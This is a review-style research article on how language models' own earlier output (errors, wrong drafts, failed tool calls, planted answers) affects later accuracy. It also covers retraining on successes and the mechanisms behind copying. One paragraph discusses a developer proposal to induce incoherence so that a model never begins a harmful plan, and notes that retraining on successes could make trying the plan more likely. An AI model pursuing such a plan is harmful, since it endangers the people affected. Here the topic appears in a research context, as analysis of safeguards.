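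The proof works backwards from the last action. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their chances of success, so the model eventually chooses the better one almost every time. Once the later actions are nearly optimal, the same argument applies to the earlier ones. Convergence can be slow. If one final move wins 90% of the time and another 80%, and the model starts out choosing them equally often, it will choose the better one only 76% of the time after ten rounds.

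The published proof describes the best play as a fixed sequence of actions, which is too simple if chance changes the situation during play. But an earlier result supports the conclusion. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model converges to the best policy if it repeatedly trains on its own games, weighting each game by its return. If a win returns 1 and a loss returns 0, the model trains only on its wins. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) extends the analysis to tasks that give rewards along the way. It too finds that conditioning on success once does not guarantee coherence.

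To save data, some methods also train on failed attempts, treating each one as a successful attempt to reach whatever result it had. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make an optimal policy worse. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and one action for each that reaches its goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time. An optimal model always chooses the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. If it aims for each goal equally often, 40% of the attempts that end at A were aimed at B. After one round of retraining on all the attempts, the model chooses the wrong action 40% of the time, and its success rate falls to 52% and does not recover with more rounds.

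The model is again learning from luck, since an attempt that aimed for B and reached A by chance is a poor example of how to reach A. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that these methods come close to the best policy if the environment is nearly deterministic. Keeping only the attempts that reached their intended goal restores convergence in other environments, but it leaves much less data and slows learning.

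### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, with the result included in each record. The network then received "victory" as its target and played against an opponent that moved at random. They trained it further on 10,000 of its own games, in which it always moved first, and then did the same again. They ran the whole experiment four times and averaged the scores, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

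| Stage | Score moving first, with "victory" | Score moving first, no target | Divergence between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.7125 | 0.5725 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.7250 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.7675 | 4.63 |

The score with "victory" as the target rose in both rounds, as the theory predicts, but mostly in the first. The network's score when it moved second also rose, from 0.615 to 0.6825, even though its further training used only games in which it moved first. The theory also predicts that after one round, the network without a target should play about as well as the original network did with one, because it has trained on that network's games. It did, scoring 0.725 compared with 0.7125. After two rounds, it scored 0.7675, below the 0.8225 that the same reasoning predicts.

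The divergence in the last column measures incoherence by how much the network's choices change when it receives "victory". It fell in the first round but ended slightly higher than it began. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the long run. In the three-card game, where everything follows the theory exactly, the same measure for the first card is 0.057 for the random players, rises to 0.059 for the model that receives "success", and then falls to 0.057, 0.044 and 0.028 over three rounds of retraining. The model wins more games at every step, even when the measure rises.

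Still, the experiment doesn't show that the network improved because it became more coherent, since retraining also taught it more about its opponent. The original training data contained every possible game once, but in random play a particular five-move game is 24 times as likely as a particular nine-move game. The network's own games contained short and long games in realistic proportions, which could have improved its play even if it had made no mistake about its own later moves. A better test would start with games against the same random opponent and check whether the network becomes more likely to make moves that help only if it plays well afterwards.

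Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well, but they did not test any language models. They also suggest that developers could use incoherence, for example by choosing training data that leads a model to underestimate its ability to carry out a complicated harmful plan, so that it never begins one. But their own theorem implies that if the plan has any chance of occurring and later training rewards its results, repeated training on successes will make the model more likely to try it.

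## Do current language models repeat and extend their own errors?

Most language models make more errors when their context already contains some, and they often repeat those errors. Models that reason at length before answering can largely ignore wrong answers to earlier questions. But many still do worse when the context contains a wrong answer to the current question, especially if that question is hard for them.

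Researchers separate the effect of errors from the effect of length by adding errors to a model's context, or removing them, and comparing what the model writes next.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the result. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, and the user names "alarm" and then "coach", the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

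All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. To test whether the models' own errors caused this drop, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier replies so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

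A reply counted as right if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. If the history shows 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth −64, the right reply is −4. Under this scoring, an old error does not by itself make later replies wrong, unlike a missed switch press when tracking whether a light is on.

Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they too got worse as errors increased. Greater size had therefore solved the problem of length, at least for 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

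Self-delusion cannot explain this result, because the list of numbers is in the context, leaving nothing about the sum hidden. If the model infers anything from its earlier replies, it is more likely to infer what kind of assistant it is imitating, and an assistant that has been wrong 50 times will probably be wrong again. Andreas's network similarly inferred an author's type from a few statements.

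Models can succeed at some long tasks despite self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave Qwen3 models of the same sizes an easier task, writing a counter that goes up by one at each step, and they kept the count correctly where they had failed to keep a running total. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short code, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. In both tasks, the current state stayed visible to the model.

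Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks. They read annotated records of AI agents' failures and judged that earlier errors had contributed to later ones in about 20% of the failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household chores. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running total, because an agent that cannot do a task will also fail at it repeatedly. Researchers could only distinguish the two explanations by rerunning the agents with the earlier errors removed.

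### Thinking, checking and forgetting

Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each reply. With thinking on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The second is that the models work on each turn afresh, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers found no references to earlier replies in the models' reasoning. That is a little puzzling, since a model must add up all the earlier words again unless it uses the previous total.

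Reasoning step by step did not prevent the decline by itself. Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, still did worse as the error rate in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues deleted the old reasoning for these models too, but the models then copied the format of their past turns and stopped reasoning, although the prompt still asked for it. The experiment therefore could not separate the two explanations.

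Gemma 3 12B, which has no thinking mode, did much better when given only the most recent turns, and it lasted longer with fewer turns. This works because the model needs only the latest total, which is rarely true of a real project. A shorter history is also easier to process, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing errors. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model's earlier output can make it less accurate even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem. However, *LEAD* (2026) compared cutting off old context with splitting a task into steps that the model handles separately, and found that separating the steps mattered more than shortening the context.

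Asking the models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context, and accuracy then collapsed earlier than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

### Errors within one long answer

The same loop can occur within a single answer. In 2023, Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and others used the term "snowballing" for cases where a model makes one false statement and then makes more to fit it.

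*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured how errors spread in long answers that a program can check item by item. Once 15% of the items so far were wrong, only about half of the next items were right. This alone is weak evidence that early errors cause later ones, because some questions are harder throughout, and a model that skips one item can have most of the later ones marked wrong for being in the wrong place.

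Amit and colleagues tested models on a very simple task. The model replaces each letter in a string of DNA with its partner, A with T and C with G. The right letter depends only on the input, so the model's earlier output should not matter. Even so, the models averaged only 37.8%. The researchers also changed letters in a model's unfinished answer and had it write the next letter again. Changing right letters to wrong ones made the next letter less likely to be right. Correcting wrong letters helped, but not as much.

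Errors anywhere in the answer had roughly twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters, so the model was not just copying what it had recently written. The result also doesn't fit snowballing in the original sense, because a wrong letter near the start doesn't require other wrong letters to support it. Length had a separate effect, 95% of which had appeared after about 67 letters. Amit and colleagues conclude that length adds limited difficulty, while the errors determine how the rest of the answer goes. The conclusion about length is less secure, because they only estimated its effect, whereas they changed the errors directly.

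### A wrong draft of the same problem

In the running total and the DNA task, the earlier errors have little to do with the next item. When people ask a model to improve its work, the error is usually in an answer to the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested the effect of such errors on 11 reasoning models, using eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. The models attempted each problem once with nothing else in the context and once after reading one or two wrong drafts, with instructions to check each draft step by step, say whether it was correct, and then give a correct solution.

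The table shows the percentage of right answers on ten problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

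GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost two thirds of its accuracy after reading a single wrong draft. GPT-5 lost one right answer out of 160 attempts. Most open models dropped 10 to 20 percentage points on the competition problems, although a few did slightly better with a wrong draft on one set.

The contrast between the commercial and open models is less clear than it looks. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and nearly all of these were easy for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that can reliably solve a problem has a good chance of spotting the errors in a draft. On another competition, GPT-5's score fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. The researchers tested the commercial models only on mathematics because of cost, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. A fair test of a newer model would need problems that it gets wrong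 about half the time.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to study how the drafts harmed the models' answers. In this game, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, so they could measure how much two solutions differed by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The models produced solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. The prompt had allowed them to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the result was much the same when the researchers removed that permission.

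The instruction to check the draft may have further lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, the model with the largest losses. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, it scored 58.6% with no draft, 42.3% with a wrong draft and no instruction to check it, and 20.5% with a wrong draft and the instruction. Adding the instruction therefore caused more than half of the loss. For other models, removing it made little difference or lowered their scores, so this seems to be a weakness of one model and not a general argument against checking.

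### Does it help to know that the draft is wrong?

In another version, the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft's answer was incorrect. On the AIME problems, this raised Nemotron-32B's score from 67.5% to 76.9%, still below its 83.8% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, several models did better with a wrong draft labelled as incorrect than with no draft, including Nemotron-32B, which rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. The label may help there because it rules out one of four options, whereas ruling out one number hardly narrows down the answer to a competition problem.

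Cheng and colleagues also examined the attempts in which a model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those attempts, Nemotron-7B scored 76.0% on the AIME problems, above its 67.5% with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5%. Models are more likely to spot the error in problems they understand, so this selection should favour them. GPT-OSS-20B's low score is therefore good evidence that a model can reject a draft and still follow it.

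The drafts came from the three open models that were best at each task. For AIME 2024, all of GPT-OSS-20B's drafts came from other models, so its fall to 17.5% shows how it handles their bad work rather than its own. To test the effect of a model's own output, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve each problem repeatedly with its previous solution in the context, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead solved each problem several times from scratch and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts, which shows that the model could do better and that reading its own solutions hurt its accuracy.

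### Why thinking helps in one case and not in the other

Sinha and colleagues found that thinking removes the effect of past errors, but Cheng and colleagues found large effects in models that think. Differences between the models can't explain this, because both studies tested Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on. Wrong totals had no effect on it in the first study, while one wrong draft cut its accuracy from 65% to 41% in the second.

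The errors differed in how relevant they were to the model's next answer. A wrong total at turn 40 has no bearing on how much to add at turn 100, so a model that works out the new turn for itself can ignore it. A wrong draft contains a method and an answer for the problem at hand, and the prompt has the model go through it line by line. Competition problems are also much harder than adding two numbers, so the model has less chance of noticing the error by finding the answer another way. Giving the model wrong drafts of different problems would show how much of the effect comes from difficulty alone.

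The comparison also weakens both explanations for why thinking helped. If reinforcement learning had made Qwen3 generally resistant to errors in its context, the model should have resisted those in the drafts too. Deleting old reasoning can't be sufficient either, because Cheng and colleagues removed the reasoning from the drafts and left only the solutions. Most plausibly, Qwen3 got the running total right because its reasoning did not use the earlier replies, so it would lose that protection when a task requires reading them.

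### The same question, again and again

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, describe a familiar experience in which a chat assistant keeps suggesting the same failed fix for a bug, then solves the problem at once in a new session. To reproduce this, they wrote conversations in which a user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user asks again without correcting it. They labeled the wrong answers as the assistant's.

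On spatial reasoning problems, such planted answers lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. On coding problems, five wrong programs in a row lowered the models' accuracy by 36%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse even though it was allowed some thinking in these tests, which is consistent with thinking giving little protection against a wrong answer to the same question.

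Repetition made the effect stronger. Three small open models lost between 10% and 42% of their accuracy after one wrong turn, and between 24% and 62% after five. Nam and colleagues also examined which wrong answers seven small models chose on a four-option science test. Random choice among the three wrong options would land on the planted answer a third of the time. After two planted turns, the planted answer made up between 45% and 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and after ten turns between 75% and 99%. The researchers had chosen the planted answers at random, so these were mostly not errors the models were already likely to make.

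A model's initial performance on a question did little to predict whether a planted answer would mislead it. This seems to conflict with the idea that errors do more harm on hard problems. But a model can also continue a long run of identical answers as a pattern, without working on the question. This is a very pure form of latching, and few real users would ask the same question ten times without comment.

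Labelling the answers as the assistant's did not make the models discount them. In spatial reasoning and coding, a single wrong suggestion from the user hurt performance slightly more than the assistant's own wrong replies. On controversial questions, however, the models abandoned their usual position more often when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply (28% of cases) than when the user expressed it (18%). Staying consistent with an earlier reply is reasonable for opinions, but it is harmful if the reply was a wrong number.

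### One wrong step in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a long one gives the model many chances to read its own mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through a correct solution, inserted a false step or some other disturbance, and let them continue. They did this at five points in each solution and collected eight continuations each time.

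The models nearly always recovered. In one example, the inserted step contained a false rule about multiplying by 9, and the model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right." The strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps, when they could reason between them. Smaller models did worse, and early errors did more harm than late ones. Recovering from a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% for most models, and made it almost five times as long for one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that such models often reach the right answer despite an error inserted into their reasoning.

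von Recum and colleagues trace the recovery to expressions of doubt. Normally about 15% of sentences in the reasoning expressed some, and the share jumped after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model reworded the reasoning without changing its content, the share fell to about 7%, and this harmless-looking change lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the others. A confident style seems to sustain itself. Rewording changes more than the amount of doubt, however, and adding the word "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate by less than one percentage point.

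These results come from problems that all nine models could solve, which are the ones where recovery should be easiest. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, included harder ones. They took correct solutions, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then ended with a wrong answer:

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
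|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first two models are ordinary chat models, and errors spread much further in them on harder material. Errors spread far less in DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three. The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. When people checked a random sample of Gemma's answers, they found that the error had spread in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Hard reasoning still had the highest rate, followed by general knowledge at 15% and school mathematics at zero.

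Part of the explanation may be that a model's answer does not always depend on what it writes beforehand. Gemma can apparently solve many school problems without relying on its written steps, so changing a number in one of those steps has no effect. In long arithmetic, the written steps hold results that the model needs later, and the same kind of change led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases.

When the error did not spread, the model had either ignored it or openly corrected it. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell which was more common. They used another language model to classify the cases, and the share it labeled as ignored ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of its instructions.

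Inserted errors also differ from the ones models make themselves. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, a different model wrote the wrong steps, and Jia and Mu point out that no model would write some of their inserted errors on its own. A model usually rates its own mistakes as plausible, so high recovery rates from inserted errors may overstate how often models catch their own errors.

### Cleaning up the context or starting again

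Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a wrong draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft. In the second, it planned its own approach to the problem without the draft, and then kept only those steps of the draft that seemed correct and useful. These are GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two of the sets of problems:

| Context | Harvard–MIT 2025 | Graduate-level science |
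|---|---|---|
| No draft | 58.6 | 47.0 |
| Wrong draft, no instruction to check it | 42.3 | 26.7 |
| Revised draft | 62.2 | 33.3 |
| Filtered draft | 45.8 | 43.7 |

Revision worked better in mathematics, and filtering worked better in science. Filtering was more dependable across all the models, perhaps because the model made its plan before the draft could influence it. Neither method restored the original accuracy in every case, and both at least doubled the amount of computation. Fine-tuning a model to drop a draft after finding an error also helped, but it made the model worse at using correct drafts.

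A simpler remedy is to delete the draft and start again, as the frustrated programmer does by opening a new session. This completely removes the influence of a wrong draft, but it also discards correct drafts, which raised the models' accuracy considerably. Models often can't tell which kind they have. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside help, and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which would be harder for them to find.

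*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examined where self-correction fails in four open models, using about 27,600 continuations of their reasoning. The models failed mainly because they did not detect their errors while writing. When the researchers inserted a statement of low confidence into the reasoning, the models tended to turn away from the wrong path, so a separate program that detects errors could help them. But even with the location of the error, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

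## Why does a model's own text pull it along?

A model may repeat or build on what it has already written for three main reasons. The first is inference. The model treats its earlier text as evidence about a hidden fact, such as what is on the menu, or about the kind of author it is imitating. Self-delusion occurs when it infers a fact this way and is wrong. The second is copying, in which the model continues a pattern of words whatever they mean. The third is consistency. In most of the text that models learn from, people stick to the answers they have given, so a model may have learned to do the same.

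These explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the earlier text:

| Explanation | The same text comes from someone else | The text has the same meaning but different words |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The pull depends on how well informed that speaker usually is | The pull stays about the same |
| Copying | The pull stays the same | The pull mostly disappears |
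| Consistency | The pull is weaker | The pull stays about the same |

The inference explanation also predicts that reliable evidence against the text will weaken its pull, while copying should continue despite such evidence. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

### Copying earlier patterns

A network's attention weighs earlier items through many small units called attention heads. Some of these, called induction heads, continue earlier patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on how networks work internally, explains them with the sequence A B C A B. A model with induction heads will tend to predict C next, because C followed B the last time.

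This takes two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer adds to each item a record of the item before it, so the C carries the information that it came after a B. Then, when the model reaches the second B, the induction head attends to the C because it came after a B, and makes another C more likely.

Catherine Olsson and others described these induction heads in 2022. The heads help a model use a new name or follow a format that it has only just seen. In small networks, removing them weakens the ability to learn from examples in the context. They also appear abruptly during training, at about the time this ability sharply improves. But they can also copy a mistake, because they work whether or not the copied words are true. In larger models, the mechanism is more complex.

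*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads work together with units called repetition neurons. The researchers gave models ten examples of a pattern and measured how often they recognised it. Switching off the repetition neurons lowered this rate by 40% to 68%, switching off the induction heads by 50% to 77%, and switching off both by more than 90%.

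Copying can reinforce itself. In 2022, Jin Xu and others showed that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. This is plausibly because each copy gives the induction heads another match. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another kind of repetition, which appears very early in training and needs no pattern in the context. It occurs when the model's attention collapses onto items that carry little information, such as line breaks.

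Researchers also disagree about whether repetition comes mainly from the training text or from the network. In a 2023 experiment, Li and others trained GPT-2 on more repetitive text and got more repetitive output. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared 17 existing small models. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, reading only the last two. Pythia-410M got stuck on a single token in 46% of its runs. Two models of similar size, trained on the same text, did so in only 1%, so the training text alone does not determine whether a model gets stuck. This is weak evidence about chat assistants, because the effect vanished in four of six models once they could read the last 16 tokens.

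A repetition loop can even form before the model has chosen any words. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that refine a whole text at once, using each rough version as input for the next. Strengthening this feedback increased repetition, and a model trained without the feedback produced almost none.

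### Repeating a call that has just failed

When an agent's command to a tool fails, the software usually adds both the command and the error message to the context. The error message should make the model less likely to repeat the command, but having the command in the context could make the model more likely to copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* measures which effect is stronger in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the tests used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars.

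The experiment compared the probabilities of four commands: one that would fail, the correct one and two other wrong ones. Before the attempt, the models gave the failing command an average probability of 0.06. Once the command and its error message were in the context, the average rose to 0.54.

To separate the effect of the command from that of the message, the experiment measured the probability of the same command in three contexts. One did not include the attempt, one included the command with a neutral reply ("Call recorded"), and one included the command with its error message. The results are natural logarithms of probabilities, so an increase of 1 multiplies a probability by about 2.7:

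- Command with neutral reply: 14.5 higher than without the attempt
- Command with error message: 17.4 higher than without the attempt

The command's presence therefore accounts for 83% of the increase (14.5 / 17.4). Both 14.5 and 17.4 are totals for a whole command. The full increase was about 1 per token, which made each token of the failed command much more likely to be written again.

The error message made repetition slightly more likely in the office tasks, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty part of the command again. Three of the models also had to repair computer programs, and there the error messages made repetition slightly less likely. Having the failed program in the context had a far larger effect.

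Further tests also point to copying. An error message that named what the model should have written made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed command in the message, so that it appeared twice, made repetition more likely. Repetition also became more likely when the same command failed a second time.

The small effect of the error message is better evidence of copying than the 83%. The 83% alone doesn't prove copying, because a model that latches could also repeat the command after the neutral reply, treating the assistant's earlier choice as a sign that the command was right. But such a model should be less likely to repeat the command after the error message, since a competent agent seldom writes exactly the same command straight after it has failed.

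Only one family, SmolLM2, included models of several sizes. Its larger models had smaller increases, mainly because they copied less. Extrapolating the trend across all six models suggests the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. The experiment cannot show whether the largest current models behave this way.

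### Describe the failure or start again?

If the words of the command cause the repetition, removing them should help. Replacing the failed command with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase in the probability of repeating it. A note saying only that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the command, not from the explanation. An instruction not to repeat failed commands left the probability almost unchanged, since the command was still there to copy.

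*Feedback That Backfires* also reports what happened when one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, worked through 24 tasks by itself:

| Context after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed commands that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Command and error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| Description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| No record of the attempt (clean restart) | 33% | 80% |
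| Command and error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |

The clean restart led to the most repetition because the program always picked the most probable token. Deleting the failed attempt restored the context that had produced it, so the model wrote the same command again. With random sampling, it might have written a different one.

The model did not solve more tasks when it repeated itself less. In one run where the program blocked exact repeats, the model kept the failed command and just added pieces of the error message to it. The instruction not to repeat led to about four more solved tasks, although it had no clear effect on repetition. The cause of this difference is unknown.

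Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends the clean restart. In Yang's mathematical model, an agent's first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. If it fails, the failure stays in the context, and each later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Deleting each failure restores p₀, so in this model a clean restart always helps. But the proof assumes that restarts are independent attempts, which is wrong for a program that always picks the most probable token. This assumption explains much of the disagreement with *Feedback That Backfires*.

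Yang's evidence comes from Verdent, a programming agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts with the same success rate would have solved 98.6%. Yang assumes that the failed attempts stayed in the context and attributes the shortfall to them. If so, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, p₁, is only 11.3%, and the agent's error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failure.

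These estimates are weak evidence, because Yang calculated two unknown probabilities from two success rates, which can fit almost any data. The shortfall could also arise because the problems left after the first attempt are harder than average. Yang accepts this explanation for another agent, USEagent, which started each attempt from scratch. USEagent solved 33.2% of its problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7%.

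Verdent solved 21% of its initial failures in two more attempts, and USEagent solved 24% of its initial failures in four. The comparison is rough because the agents differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that keeping the failures in the context did harm. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it reread its own solutions, which is better evidence for restarting.

### From one answer to the next question

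Copying a command is different from letting one answer influence the answer to another question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this influence in 22 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models played respondents in an opinion survey. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then measured the probability of the model answering "Yes" to a different question about chess. The test used 3,600 pairs of questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups.

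Switching the first answer between "Yes" and "No" changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except Qwen3-0.6B, where the change was 71 points.

Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with many dimensions. Changing the first answer from "No" to "Yes" moves that position. Armstrong averaged these movements over many questions to find a single direction for each model. When Armstrong removed the differences along this direction from a range of layers, at most 17% of the first answer's effect remained in any model. Removing a random direction left most or all of the effect.

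The models therefore represent their answers to different questions in a similar way, but earlier answers do not affect later ones the same way in every model. If the models simply copied earlier answers, a "Yes" would make another "Yes" more likely. This happened for most pairs of questions in the three base models, which had not had instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a "Yes" made another "Yes" less likely for most pairs.

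Some of these reversals make sense, since someone who calls chess a sport may deny that it is mainly a hobby. But every model was given the same questions, so their meaning cannot explain the differences between models. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the second answer moved in the same direction as the first for 93% of pairs, compared with 48% after instruction tuning. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, and a general tendency to be consistent would not reverse so easily.

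Armstrong's results don't show whether authorship matters, because the first answer always appeared as the model's own. Armstrong also chose that answer, which the model might not have given otherwise. In three models, even the gentlest method of removing the direction flipped at least a fifth of the answers to questions asked on their own. The direction therefore seems to carry some of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as its record of the earlier answer.

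### The same words from a different speaker

The most direct way to test whether authorship matters is to present the same text as the model's own or as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models with no special training in reasoning by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long solutions.

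The models corrected far fewer errors in their own replies than in users' messages. Tsui calls the relative difference the "self-correction blind spot", and it averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in a user's message corrects only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often contained the knowledge needed to correct the error. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

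Copying alone cannot explain this result, because the words were the same in both places. But putting the error in the model's reply instead of the user's message changed both the speaker and the model's task, which was now to continue a reply instead of starting a new one in response to the user. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the text's role in the conversation, and does not claim that the models recognise their own work.

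The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted, so it does not show how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models then caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had known enough to correct at least that share. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a remedy based on the same idea, having a model review its work in a new session as if it came from outside, but does not measure whether the change of role is what helps.

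Other experiments changed only a sentence about who wrote the text. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a question correctly. The models abandoned their correct answers in 48.7% of cases when the argument had no label, and in 55.7% when a note said the model had written it in an earlier session. The rate rose for every model, by 0.5 to 18.7 percentage points. However, the team did not label the same argument as another model's, so naming any author might have had some effect.

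Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, made that comparison with 40 model versions. On a seven-point scale, the models rated the same answer only 0.105 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. In a related test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test could not have detected a difference in how readily they made corrections under each label.

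A sentence saying who wrote the text thus had less effect than moving the text into the model's own turn, although the experiments also used different tasks. The users' wrong suggestions in the tests by Nam and colleagues showed that text in the model's own turn doesn't always have the stronger pull.

### False beliefs and habits

The experiment closest to the causal theory measured confidence as well as answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, with its first answer either visible or hidden. In most versions, it also received advice that supposedly came from another model.

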